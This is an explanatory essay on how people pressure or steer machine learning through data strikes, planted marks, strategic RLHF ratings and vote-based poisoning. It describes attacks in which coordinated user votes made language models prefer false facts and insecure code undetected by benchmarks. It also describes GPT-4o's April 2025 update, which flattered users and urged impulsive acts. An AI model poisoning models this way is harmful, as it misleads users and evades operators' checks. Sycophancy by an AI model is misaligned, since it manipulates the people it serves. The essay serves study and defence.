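People on a data strike want the operator to notice that their data are missing, so the strike needs no hidden mark. Vincent and colleagues' data leverage framework describes three ways the public can put pressure on a technology company. People can withhold or delete data. They can supply harmful data, for instance by playing music they dislike in an empty room. Or they can give their data to a competitor, which the researchers call *conscious data contribution*.

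If an operator detects harmful data and deletes them, it has less to train on, just as if people had withheld their data in a strike. AdNauseam, a browser extension that clicks on every advert a user sees, could have this effect, because a search company that can't identify the real clicks may have to discard them all.

Giving data to a competitor does not change the first company's training data. The competitor presumably wants the data too, so this is not strategic data manipulation unless the contributors also delete their data from the first company.

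### What a strike by 30 per cent of users does

*Data Strikes* (Vincent, Hecht and Sen, 2019) simulates strikes and boycotts against a film recommender. It uses two datasets from the film website MovieLens, one with a million ratings from 6,040 users and the other with 20 million ratings. In the simulation, strikers delete all their ratings but keep using the service as guests, who see films ranked by average rating. Boycotters delete their ratings and stop using the service.

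The simulated strike did not halve the system's accuracy, although MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) reported that a strike by 30 per cent of users could cut it by 50 per cent. Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike* applied the 30 per cent figure to Netflix, where it equalled about 55 million subscribers.

To measure accuracy, the researchers held back some of each user's ratings and counted how many of those films the user had given at least four stars. If the count was ten, for example, they took the recommender's top ten from the held-back films and checked how many of them the user had given at least four stars. These are the results for the smaller dataset.

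| | Well-liked films found |
|---|---|
| Nobody strikes | 77.4% |
| 30% of users strike | 76.7% |
| Nobody gets personal recommendations | 76.0% |
| 30% of users boycott | 53.9% |

The strike lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, or less than 1 per cent of its starting value. Personal recommendations score only 1.4 points higher than a list of films ranked by average rating, so the "50 per cent" is the share of the *benefit of personalisation* that the strike removed. In the larger dataset, a strike by the same share of users removed 37 per cent of that benefit.

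Those 1.4 points may still be worth a lot of money. Vincent, Hecht and Sen cite Netflix's estimate that personalisation brings in a billion dollars and makes people two to four times as likely to engage with what it recommends. Their measure probably understates the benefit, because it only scores how well the recommender ranks films that people had already chosen to watch. Most of those films got high ratings, so even a random order does fairly well. The researchers also point out that a strike by 37.5 per cent of users took the recommender back to the accuracy of a method from 1999. On this measure, though, two decades of progress had added only about a percentage point.

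The strikers themselves bore most of the loss. As guests, they lost all personal recommendations, while other users lost 25.4 per cent of the benefit in the smaller dataset and 4.2 per cent in the larger one. Strikers made up 30 per cent of users, so they account for about 30 of the 50 points lost in the smaller dataset and 30 of the 37 lost in the larger. In the larger dataset, other users lost a quarter of the benefit only once 77 per cent of users were on strike.

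### Why missing data matter less than altered data

If strikers are a random sample of users, the remaining data have the same distribution as before, so the learner has less evidence for the same model. With unlimited data, such a strike would not change the model unless every user joined.

Withholding a limited amount of data usually has a small effect. Suppose a service estimates a film's average rating from 1,000 ratings, which typically differ from the average by one star. The typical error of an average of $n$ ratings is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so here it is about 0.032 stars. If 30 per cent of the raters delete their ratings, the error rises to 0.038 stars, and if 1 per cent do, it rises by 0.5 per cent. Yet 1 per cent of contributors can be more than enough to plant a rare mark, because they concentrate on inputs for which there is almost no other evidence.

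The same arithmetic makes a gift of data valuable to a small competitor, which is still at the stage where each extra example helps a lot. Vincent and Hecht (2021), in *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage” Against Technology Companies?*, simulated a large company with a full dataset and a small one with almost nothing. They measured how far donated data closed the gap:

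$$\frac{\text{small company's score}-\text{baseline}}{\text{large company's score}-\text{baseline}}.$$

If the baseline accuracy is 50 per cent, the large company's is 100 per cent and the small company's is 70 per cent, the ratio is 0.4. If the donors also delete their data from the large company and its accuracy falls to 90 per cent, the ratio rises to 0.5.

The tests covered four tasks: two kinds of recommendation, classifying photographs and detecting toxic comments. On all four, data from 20 per cent of users took the small company at least 80 per cent of the way to the best possible performance. In some cases, data from 5 per cent of users took it halfway. But these scores come from tests on the small company's own contributors. A recommender that works well for a fifth of the population can still offer newcomers nothing personal, and good recommendations don't give a start-up the capital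 or the customers that its rival has.

A strike by people who share unusual tastes can do more damage to others, because fewer of the remaining users can stand in for the strikers. Vincent, Hecht and Sen simulated strikes by half the members of various groups and compared the effect on the other half with that on users outside the group. When half the horror fans went on strike, the rest lost 0.24 per cent of their well-liked films, about seven times as much as other users. The ratio was about four for women and nine for under-18s. The pattern isn't reliable, since a strike by artists slightly improved the recommendations other artists received.

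Such a strike might drive a whole group of customers to a competitor. It also does the most harm to the people the strikers are most likely to care about. For example, women who strike over a company's discriminatory practices would mainly make its service worse for other women.

This damage doesn't reach other users until the operator retrains, because deleting data doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. In the simulations, the company always retrains after the strikers delete their data, but a real company could keep the old weights, which Vincent and colleagues call *data laundering*. Strikers can lose their own recommendations immediately, because the service no longer has their history. A strike probably works faster against a service that needs fresh data, such as one that predicts traffic, than against one that recommends old films.

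### Who pays and who benefits

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups often fail to act in their members' common interest. If everyone benefits whether or not they helped, each person does best to let others do the work. Economists call this *free riding*.

Suppose a strike could win a privacy policy worth €50 to each of a platform's million users, and that striking costs each participant €5 in worse recommendations. Everybody would be better off if all of them struck and won. But one person gains from joining only if

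$$\delta\times 50>5,$$

where $\delta$ is the amount by which that person's participation raises the chance of success. It would have to be more than ten percentage points, and among a million users it will be close to zero.

The film simulations suggest that this problem gets worse as platforms grow. In both datasets, strikers lost all the benefit of personalisation, while non-strikers kept about three quarters of it in the smaller dataset and nearly all in the larger. A free rider on a large platform therefore gets any concession the strike wins and keeps almost all the benefit of personalisation.

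Vincent, Hecht and Sen call a strike by 30 per cent of users realistic because surveys in Europe and the United States found that 28 to 35 per cent of consumers had boycotted a product or bought one for political reasons. This is weak support, because avoiding a product once is very different from joining a particular strike at the same time as millions of others. People also find it hard to stop using services they like. Vincent and colleagues cite a study in which only a minority of people who deleted the dating app Grindr tried to close their accounts or remove their data.

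Campaigns do better when taking part brings a benefit of its own. MIT Technology Review describes how millions of people left WhatsApp in January 2021, after Facebook announced that it would share WhatsApp data with the rest of the company. Facebook then delayed the change. People who moved to Signal or Telegram protected their own messages whatever Facebook did, so they had a reason to go even if nobody followed. (The episode says little about training data, because Facebook may simply have feared losing customers.)

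Planting a mark in CVs also rewards its users individually, since only CVs that carry the mark get the tag. But a freelancer who learns of the mark after training can still free ride by adding it to a CV, while only the members who altered their training data risk punishment from the platform. Secrecy keeps outsiders from using the mark but makes it harder to recruit members.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that small groups of similar people can overcome such problems if they can punish members who don't cooperate. Users of a search engine or a film service would struggle to do this because they rarely know one another and can't see what others click or delete. The researcher Ali Alkhatib told MIT Technology Review that he doubts people who use a search engine for five seconds will see themselves as a community. Vincent and colleagues suggest software that shows participants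 how much data a company has lost, which could at least persuade them that others are taking part.

### Drivers who decline low offers

Drivers for DoorDash, an American food-delivery platform, faced the same difficulty in #DeclineNow, a campaign in which they urged one another to decline badly paid orders. When a driver declines an order, DoorDash offers it to other drivers for slightly more money.

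Refusing orders is only partly strategic data manipulation. A refusal immediately changes what a running system does with an order, without retraining. It changes a model only if the company later trains on the record of refusals, for example to predict what pay drivers will accept.

Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner modelled the campaign in *Decline Now* (2024). They found that it always raises drivers' average earnings, but that a driver gains by joining only when there are not many more drivers than the orders require.

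An invented example shows how both can be true. Orders start at €5, each refusal adds €1, and members refuse anything below €7. Suppose first that drivers are scarce, so everyone who waits gets an order. A member then earns €7, while a non-member accepts the first offer and often earns only €5 or €6, so a driver gains by joining.

Suppose many drivers are waiting for each order, half of them are members, and the platform picks drivers at random. Half the time, the first driver it asks is a non-member, who takes the order for €5. A quarter of the time, a member refuses and a non-member then takes it for €6. In the remaining quarter, the price reaches €7, and members and non-members are equally likely to get the order.

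| Average earnings per order | Without the campaign | With the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| All members together | €2.50 | €0.88 |
| All non-members together | €2.50 | €4.88 |
| Both | €5.00 | €5.75 |

The campaign raises total pay by 15 per cent, but members lose about two thirds of their income and non-members nearly double theirs. Each member would be better off leaving, and the campaign would then collapse.

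*Contesting Algorithmic Systems*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, names taking shifts and dividing workers into segments as effective strategies. Shifts reduce the number of drivers waiting at any one time, which moves the market towards the case where refusing an order costs little. But drivers must stay at home when it is not their turn, so the organisers have another agreement to enforce.

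### Two groups and one model

Groups that overcome free riding may still interfere with each other. Karan and colleagues had two collectives of equal size plant marks in the freelancers' CVs at the same time. Both collectives were less successful when they used the same symbol for different tags, but neither lost much when they used different symbols for the same tag.

Success rates fell most with the two symbols that the text-splitting software could not distinguish. Groups that had succeeded almost every time on their own could fall to nearly 25 per cent, and one group needed almost twice as many members as the other to succeed. With a pair of symbols that the software could distinguish, both groups succeeded almost completely once they were large enough. In a further test, adding a third group with the same target as one of the first two helped the group that shared its target and hurt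 the other.

Karan and colleagues also simulated groups of 10 to 50 users who gave ten films the highest or lowest possible rating. Two groups promoting different films helped each other, as did two groups demoting different films. A promoting group and a demoting group hindered each other, even when the researchers chose groups with tastes as far apart as possible. This is probably because this kind of recommender describes all users and films with the same few patterns, so ratings of one film affect its predictions for others.

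Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, extended the theory of planted signals to cover such cases. Let groups A and B have shares $\alpha_A$ and $\alpha_B$ of the data. As before, $\xi$ is the share of the base distribution that already carries A's mark. The *overlap* $\omega$ is the share of B's altered examples that carry A's mark as well, or that the model can't distinguish from examples that do. With an ideal learner, and with outsiders who all favour one rival label, A's success is at least

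$$S_A\ \ge\ 1-\frac{1-\alpha_A-\alpha_B}{\alpha_A}\,\xi-\frac{\alpha_B}{\alpha_A}\,\omega$$

if the groups have different targets. If they have the same target, the last term disappears.

In an example with 25,000 CVs, two groups have 250 members each. Group A wants the model to associate its mark with "database administrator", and group B wants its own mark associated with "web developer". About 25 outsiders already use A's mark ($\xi=0.001$), and the model treats 40 per cent of B's CVs as if they carried A's mark too. In the worst case, those 100 CVs cancel 100 of A's and the outsiders cancel another 25, which leaves 125 of A's 250 and a guarantee of about 50 per cent. Without B, A's guarantee would be 90 per cent.

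If B is twice as large, 200 of its CVs count against A, and A's guarantee drops to about 10 per cent. B's guarantee is then about 75 per cent, assuming the overlap is the same in both directions and B's mark is as rare as A's. If the groups are the same size and use identical marks, neither has any guarantee.

If both groups want "database administrator", the 2025 formula no longer counts B's CVs against A, and the guarantee is 90 per cent again. But the formula doesn't count those CVs as support for A's label. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, the fuller 2026 treatment, does. It compares the evidence for and against the target label at each marked input, and counts another group as an ally, a neutral or an adversary according to which label its data support there. If B's 100 overlapping CVs are spread over the possible inputs in the same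 way as A's, A in effect has 350 members on its mark and a guarantee of 93 per cent. If the two groups use identical marks, A in effect has 500 members and a guarantee of 95 per cent.

| Two groups of 250 | Different targets | Same target |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 90% | 90% |
| 40% overlap | 50% | 93% |
| Identical marks | no guarantee | 95% |

The 2026 paper proves a general version for any number of equal groups. Groups that plant the same label on the same inputs count as one large group, while groups that use unrelated marks count separately. If equal groups plant different labels on the same inputs, they lose their guarantees, and recruiting more members to every group does not help.

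In a simulation, four groups of similar size used the same mark and controlled 40 per cent of the data between them. Their average guarantee was 97 per cent when they all wanted the same label and near zero when each wanted a different one. When they agreed on the label but one group was far larger than the rest, the average was only 25 per cent. The small groups would benefit from the large group's work, but they have too little data of their own to be sure of it.

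The researchers also trained ordinary classifiers on artificial data and on US census records while two groups altered the data. With gradient-boosted trees, a common method for tables of data, the groups did at least as well as the theory guaranteed in all 60 comparisons. With logistic regression, which can represent only simple patterns, they fell short in two. This is decent support for the theory's bounds, although in 17 of the 60 cases the bounds guaranteed nothing, so no result could have contradicted them.

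To calculate its guarantee, a group needs to know what marks the other groups are planting. If it doesn't know, it can assume that every member of every other group is working against it, but then neither of two equal-sized groups has a guarantee. The groups could avoid this by agreeing on their marks in advance, but a group that hides its mark from the operator usually hides it from other groups too.

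### Members who make mistakes

Members of one group can also obstruct each other. In the CV experiment in *Sync or Sink*, members' mistakes did much more damage when they affected labels as well as symbols. The paper treats the members who make mistakes as a second group with its own data, so it can analyse the damage with much the same formula.

Suppose 40 members of a group of 100 use the wrong symbol but the right label. If the model can't tell the symbols apart, these members are as useful as the rest. If it can, the model learns nothing about the agreed symbol from their CVs, and the group works as if it had 60 members. The 40 don't work against the group in either case.

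If the same 40 people also use a wrong label, they can harm the group. When the model confuses the symbols and all 40 CVs carry the same rival label, they cancel 40 correct CVs and leave the group with the strength of 20. A member who gets only the features wrong therefore takes away at most their own contribution, while one who also gets the label wrong can cancel another member's.

This explains the direction of the results better than their size. In the experiment, members who made label errors chose a skill at random. With ten skills, 40 mistaken members would give each skill only about four CVs, far too few to outweigh the 60 correct ones in an ideal learner. Yet success fell steeply, which the formula can explain only by the learner's own error. A real model that has seen a few dozen marked CVs has learned the mark only weakly, and contradictory examples seem to weaken it further. This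 fits the finding that label errors did less damage to groups with 1 per cent of the data than to groups with 0.5 per cent.

The harm from mistakes also depended on the target label. Among groups that could change labels and had at least 0.25 per cent of the data, mistakes did less harm to those that targeted the rare label "database administrator" than to those that targeted the common "software developer". Among groups that could change only the text, mistakes did more harm to those that targeted the rare label, perhaps because few members have that label and each mistake wastes one of them.

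Members of real campaigns have to do more than put a symbol after every 20 words. *Sync or Sink* cites research on fan groups whose organisers had to write detailed instructions, allow for different devices and teach members how to use the platform. A group that also has to keep its mark secret can't post a correction where all its members will see it.

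## Strategic feedback in the training of language models

People who plant a mark in CVs have to recruit others and get them all to follow the same instructions. A rater who judges a language model's answers needs neither a mark nor a group, because the operator asks the rater directly what the model should do and then trains it to do that.

### From human choices to a trained model

The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). As Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) explain in *Constraining Participation*, a language model writes two answers to the same prompt and a rater picks the better one. The operator uses many such choices to fit a *reward model*, a second model that predicts, as a score, how people would rate an answer. The operator then trains the language model to write answers that score well.

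To fit the scores, researchers generally assume that a rater prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ with probability

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}},$$

where $r$ is the score. If raters choose $A$ 73 per cent of the time, the scores differ by 1. If they choose it 88 per cent of the time, the scores differ by 2.

In the last step, the operator looks for the *policy* $\pi$, the rule by which the model answers, that maximises

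$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,D(\pi,\pi_0).$$

The second term penalises moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$, with strength $\beta$. A popular shortcut, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the raters' choices. With either method, the operator sees which answer a rater chose but not why.

### How a rater gains by exaggerating

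A rater who can only pick the better of two answers can't say how much better it is. Over many choices, though, a stronger preference produces more consistent choices. A rater with a mild preference for short answers will choose the shorter one perhaps 73 per cent of the time. If they instead choose it every time, the operator will conclude that they care a great deal about length.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, shows how much damage this can do. In a simplified version of their example, ten raters help to train a model that can answer questions about cars in one of two styles.

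| | Accuracy | Mentions of one tyre brand | Bullet points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Style B | 0 | 1 | 11 |

Nine raters each give accuracy a weight of 1 and care about nothing else. The tenth works for the tyre company and gives a weight of 1 to mentions of its brand. Style A is worth 90 to the raters in total and style B is worth 1, so the operator chooses A if everyone is honest. But suppose the tenth rater always picks the answer with more bullet points, as if they gave bullet points a weight of 10 and cared about nothing else. Style B then appears to be worth 110, and the operator chooses it. The tenth rater gains 1, and the other nine lose 10 each.

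Nobody, including the tenth rater, wants bullet points. Bullet points are useful for the lie because no other rater's choices count against them, much as few ordinary CVs count against a rare mark.

In the general version, the loss can be almost as large as the whole benefit of the best policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues analyse a method that estimates each rater's preferences and maximises the total. They show that a method that protects the worst-off rater isn't strategyproof either. Suppose one rater cares only about accuracy, and another cares equally about accuracy and friendliness. A balanced answer is worth 0.5 to each of them, while a blunt, more accurate one is worth 0.75 to the first and 0.375 to the second. The method picks the balanced answer. If the first rater pretends to hate friendliness, the balanced answer appears worthless to that rater, so the method picks the blunt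 one to protect them.

### Why a strategyproof method can do badly

A method is strategyproof if raters can't gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no strategyproof method can guarantee a good policy. With $k$ raters, any such method will in the worst case achieve at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare, meaning the total value of the policy to the raters, however much data it uses.

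The proof treats training as a voting problem. It considers one prompt with several possible answers, where each rater gives a value of 1 to their favourite, very slightly less to their second choice, and almost nothing to the rest. A training method that settles on one answer is then a voting rule, and if nobody can gain by misreporting to the method, nobody can gain by lying under the voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, such a rule must either always follow the same voter's preferences or have at most two answers that can ever win.

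Both kinds of rule can go badly wrong. Suppose ten raters each value answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rule obeys the first rater. That rater's favourite may be everyone else's last choice, while that rater's second choice is everyone else's favourite. The rule then picks an answer worth about 1 in total when it could have picked one worth almost 10. A rule limited to two answers fails whenever the raters all prefer some other answer.

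Picking the dictator at random doesn't solve the problem. If each of the ten raters has a different favourite but the same second choice, any favourite is worth about 1 in total and the shared second choice is worth almost 10, but no dictator would choose it. A lottery could also include rules that can only pick one of two answers, one of which might be the shared second choice. But if there are enough answers that could be the shared second choice, the lottery must give at least one of them only a tiny chance, and the proof makes that answer the shared second choice.

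### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues get around the theorem by adding the assumption that the model can raise or lower each feature of its answers independently of the others. (Formally, the average feature values that policies can reach must fill a box, or *hyperrectangle*.) The best policy then depends only on the sign of each weight, because it makes every feature with a positive weight as large as possible and every feature with a negative weight as small as possible.

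For each feature, the operator can now take the median of the raters' weights. If a rater wants more of a feature and the median is positive, they already have what they want. If the median is negative, claiming a larger positive weight doesn't change it, just as reporting 16 instead of 6 did not change the median of five numbers. In the car example, the median weight is 1 for accuracy and 0 for bullet points, whatever the tenth rater claims.

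The operator sees only choices, not weights, so the full method has to allow for estimation error:

1. Estimate each rater's weights from that rater's own comparisons.
2. Mark out a region around each estimate that probably contains the true weights.
3. Find all the medians that are possible if each rater's weights lie somewhere in their region.
4. Judge every policy by the possible median that is least favourable to it, and choose the policy that does best on this test.

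The last step is why they call the method *pessimistic*. Its guarantee is approximate, because chance can give a small weight the wrong sign and a rater might insure against this by exaggerating. With $n$ comparisons per rater and $d$ features, the most that a rater can gain by misreporting is, with high probability, proportional to

$$\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Four times as many comparisons roughly halve this limit. The factor $\kappa$ is large if the comparisons tell the operator little about some of the things the model could be trained to do. The rater can't change $\kappa$, because the operator chooses the questions.

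If raters are honest, the policy falls short of the best one by an amount that grows roughly with $\sqrt{d/k}+k\sqrt{d/n}$. Adding raters shrinks the first term but enlarges the second. To double the number of raters without increasing the second term, an operator therefore needs four times as many comparisons from each rater, or eight times as many in total.

The first part shrinks only if the median weight approaches the mean as more raters join, which doesn't happen when preferences are skewed. If a tenth of raters give some feature a weight of 10 and the rest give it 0, the mean is 1 and the median stays at 0 however many raters the operator hires. A median disregards extreme weights from a minority, whether they reflect a strong need or a lie.

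The box assumption is also strong. A model can't make its answers both as short and as thorough as possible. Even the car example violates it, since a model with only two styles can't combine accuracy with bullet points.

### How likely the worst cases are

The factor of $1/k$, which is 1/1000 for an operator with a thousand raters, describes an unusual population in which each rater's favourite answer is worthless to all the others. If raters largely agree, a random dictator does well, because almost any of them would choose a good policy.

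Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, measured how much welfare a random dictator would lose with real preferences. They used people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers, the last from 2,387 annotators. In theory, the loss has no limit, and it is worst when a small group has a very strong preference and a large majority has a weak preference the other way. That pattern did not arise in the four datasets, and the random dictator lost only a limited fraction of the best possible welfare. The study assumes that people's recorded choices are honest, so it measures the welfare lost to strategyproofness but not the harm done by misreporting.

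Deliberate lying may also be a smaller problem than carelessness and confusion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often give ratings without holding a real opinion, or make one up on the spot. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

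Some paid raters lie strategically, though the clearest evidence is of lying for money. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) cite findings that many workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk lie in screening questions, for instance about their experience, to get better-paid tasks. Workers who lie to get a job may not care what the model learns.

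To steer a model well, a rater also needs some idea of how the operator combines ratings and what other raters want. But the rule can be simple enough to guess. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that the usual practice of pooling everyone's choices amounts to a *Borda count*, in which an answer scores a point each time a voter ranks it above another. Suppose three raters rank three answers A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. Answer A gets 8 points and B gets 7. If the two who prefer B falsely say that C is better than A, A drops to 6 and B wins. To try this, they only need to suspect that A is B's main rival.

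### Paying for honesty

Economists usually counter strategic reporting by charging people for their influence. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues study groups that share the cost of one model, such as departments of a company. Each group reports how much it values every possible answer, and the operator maximises the total reported value minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without payments, a group that sees some value in every answer but prefers some to others can always gain by understating the value of its least favourite.

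In an invented example, two departments start from a model that gives formal and casual answers equally often. The first values a formal answer at 0.6 and a casual one at 0.4, and the second values them the other way round. If both report honestly, their reports cancel out and the model stays evenly split. If the first instead claims values of 1 and 0 while the second stays honest, training with a standard penalty produces a model that answers formally 69 per cent of the time. The first department's average value, measured by its true preferences, rises from 0.50 to 0.54.

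VCG payments charge each group for the loss its report causes the others, and Sun and colleagues adapt them to include the penalty. In the example, the lie raises the first department's payment by about 0.11, far more than the department gains from lying. They also prove that a group can gain only a little by lying if the errors in the operator's measurements of preferences are small.

Such payments suit customers who buy a model together, but are much harder to use with raters, who expect the operator to pay them, or with people who use a chatbot for free. Operators can instead pay raters for quality. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a trial with 90 people on the research platform Prolific. Each judged nine pairs of answers, including two hidden check questions, and those who got both right earned a bonus of half the base pay. Liu, Wang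 and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, argue that checks against experts work poorly because honest annotators differ, and propose checking whether each annotator is self-consistent.

These schemes reward effort, which a strategic rater is willing to make. The tyre company's employee can answer a check question correctly if it has nothing to do with tyres or bullet points. This rater, who always picks bullet points, might even score higher on a consistency test than an honest rater who wavers.

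### Weighting raters by accuracy

An operator that can't use money can pay in influence. In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Hao and Duan ask each rater for the probability that one answer is better than the other. The operator later learns which answer really was better, as a 1 or a 0, and multiplies the rater's weight by

$$1-\alpha\times(\text{average squared error}),$$

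where $\alpha$ is a small number. Raters want to keep as much weight as possible.

Raters scored by squared error do best by reporting what they believe. A rater who believes that the probability is 0.7 expects an error of 0.21 if they report 0.7, and 0.30 if they report 1. Other formulas can reward lying. For example, a platform might give full weight to a report within 0.2 of the outcome, half weight to one within 0.5, and none otherwise. A rater who believes 0.6 then expects a weight of 0.3 for an honest report and 0.6 for claiming 0.8 or more. In their 2026 paper, Hao and Duan show that workers can also gain by lying under a common method that gives more weight to those who agree with the majority, because they can side with the majority instead of reporting what they believe.

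They prove that with their rule the operator's total error over $T$ rounds exceeds that of the best single rater by at most $3\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$ for $N$ raters. The bound on the average excess per round shrinks towards zero, but slowly. With five raters and weekly updates, it is still about 0.27 after almost two years, which is more than the error of 0.25 from always answering "50 per cent". Their experiments were more encouraging, with the most accurate worker's share of influence rising to over 0.9.

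The rule depends on the operator later learning the right answer, as happens in the 2026 paper, where drivers report whether a road is congested and sensors in the pavement later show whether it was. Hao and Duan note that generic crowdsourcing tasks have no such check. An operator who asks people whether a joke is in poor taste, for example, has no sensor to verify their answers.

Hao and Duan also assume that raters want weight for its own sake. A rater who cares about one topic could build up influence by being honest about everything else, then use it to lie about that topic.

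### Voting on each question

According to the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), when raters disagree about values, fitting a reward is a way of combining their preferences and not just an estimation problem, and voting theory offers many other ways to combine them. Wojtowicz and colleagues study rules that settle each choice between two answers by a separate vote. A rater's report counts only as a vote for one answer, so raters cannot exaggerate how strongly they prefer it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that these rules are strategyproof if each person's welfare is the sum of what they get from all the separate choices.

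They also show that ordinary pooled RLHF comes close to such a rule. In their setting, if 60 per cent of raters choose one answer and 40 per cent the other, training has the same overall effect on welfare as picking a rater at random for each question and following their choice. If every rater's choices are fully consistent, nobody can gain by lying.

This result differs from the Borda example, where two raters did gain, because the scores are used differently. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a model that chooses randomly between two answers, with a higher probability of choosing the one with the higher score. In the Borda example, the operator takes the highest-scoring of three answers, so a false vote about C can change whether A or B wins. A chatbot can write any number of answers to a prompt, and if its training also pushes it hard towards the highest score, its raters are probably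 closer to the Borda case.

Voting also ignores how strongly people hold their honest preferences. To protect people whom the majority would harm, an operator could maximise total welfare while ensuring that nobody falls below some minimum. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to calculate such a policy, and in the data on language-model answers it removed the worst outcomes but lowered average welfare. However, it would probably give people a reason to claim that they were being harmed, as the method that protects the worst-off rater does.

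### Users who can only prompt and vote

Operators also collect votes from ordinary users. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 users about the feedback buttons in ChatGPT, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down. They conclude that the design encourages quick, individual reactions and discourages feedback from groups. But the design doesn't stop a person from voting many times or a group from coordinating elsewhere.

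In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested what an attacker could do by only writing prompts and voting on the answers. The model writes all the answers, so the attacker can't simply submit a false text for training. The researchers mixed the attacker's votes with ordinary feedback and trained open models with 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

In one experiment, an attacker supplied 200 of 2,000 training examples to make a model accept a made-up fact about an imaginary animal. When researchers made the model choose between the false statement and a true one, it chose the false one 51 or 65 per cent of the time, depending on the version of the attack, up from 5 per cent. The lower figure is about what random choice would give, so that version removed the model's preference for the true statement but barely made it prefer the false one.

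With false financial news, 100 bad votes among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate at which the model chose the false report from 34 per cent to 73 per cent. The model was therefore already unreliable on this subject before the attack. Success depended mainly on the number of bad votes and much less on their share of the total. Other researchers have found the same pattern with planted documents. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is because ordinary votes concern other subjects and so do little to cancel the bad ones. The model's scores on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so an operator that relied on such a test would not notice the attack.

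The model mostly did not repeat false facts when it answered in its own words. It went back to what it had known before, even when the attacker supplied 2,000 of the 5,000 examples. When the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000, the model gave the false answer 16 per cent of the time. The attacker was much more successful at teaching bad coding habits. After 200 bad votes among 2,000 examples, the model wrote code with a particular security flaw in 60 per cent of open-ended tasks. The researchers' explanation is that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to make it believe something new.

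The result also depends on the training method. Most of the experiments used a method that learns from single upvotes and downvotes. With DPO, the model gave the false answer in about 11 per cent of forced choices and 5 per cent of open-ended answers. The researchers call these effects comparable, but 11 per cent is far below the earlier figure of 51 per cent. They could not test the safeguards of commercial systems, which may filter votes before training.

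An operator could try to detect unreliable voters. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes filtering and weighting users' choices with a quality signal based on the performance gap between models. This might catch careless users more easily than someone who lies about one subject and votes sensibly on everything else.

An operator that ignored all user feedback would lose useful information. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) asked models to revise flawed answers from real conversations, with and without the users' written comments. With the comments, a large model fixed 89 per cent of the problems, up from 70 per cent without them, and a small model fixed 53 per cent, up from 26. Another AI model, used as a judge, often failed to recognise the better revision. An operator that lets a model decide which feedback to keep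 may therefore discard useful comments.

### The sycophantic update of April 2025

User votes can make a model's behaviour worse even if nobody is trying to steer it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

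OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so their votes probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. OpenAI does not say how much of the shift the votes caused.

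These users were naive in Cen and colleagues' sense, because they voted for answers they liked without trying to influence the next version of the model. Strategic voters would have had to outweigh or outwit them, but millions of honest reactions could favor the same kind of answer without coordination. A strategyproof method would not have helped, since it only ensures that people report what they actually like.

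Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users, which relied partly on the same kind of votes. A trial like that can't reveal a fault that users enjoy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users seemed to like it. After the release, OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day.

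In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later said that it would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when user trials looked good.

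## Public text written to influence language models

People who publish on the web can influence a chatbot's answers without rating them or even using the chatbot. In 2026, pranksters, sellers and a government contractor published text for this purpose. In most of the reported successes the model probably did not change, although press reports often call the practice "poisoning" a model.

### Training and retrieval

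Published text can influence a chatbot's answer in two ways. An operator may collect a page and train a model on it, along with trillions of other words. Or a search tool may fetch the page when somebody asks a question, which is called *retrieval*. The chatbot's software then gives the model both the question and the page's text to use in its answer. Retrieval does not change the model's weights.

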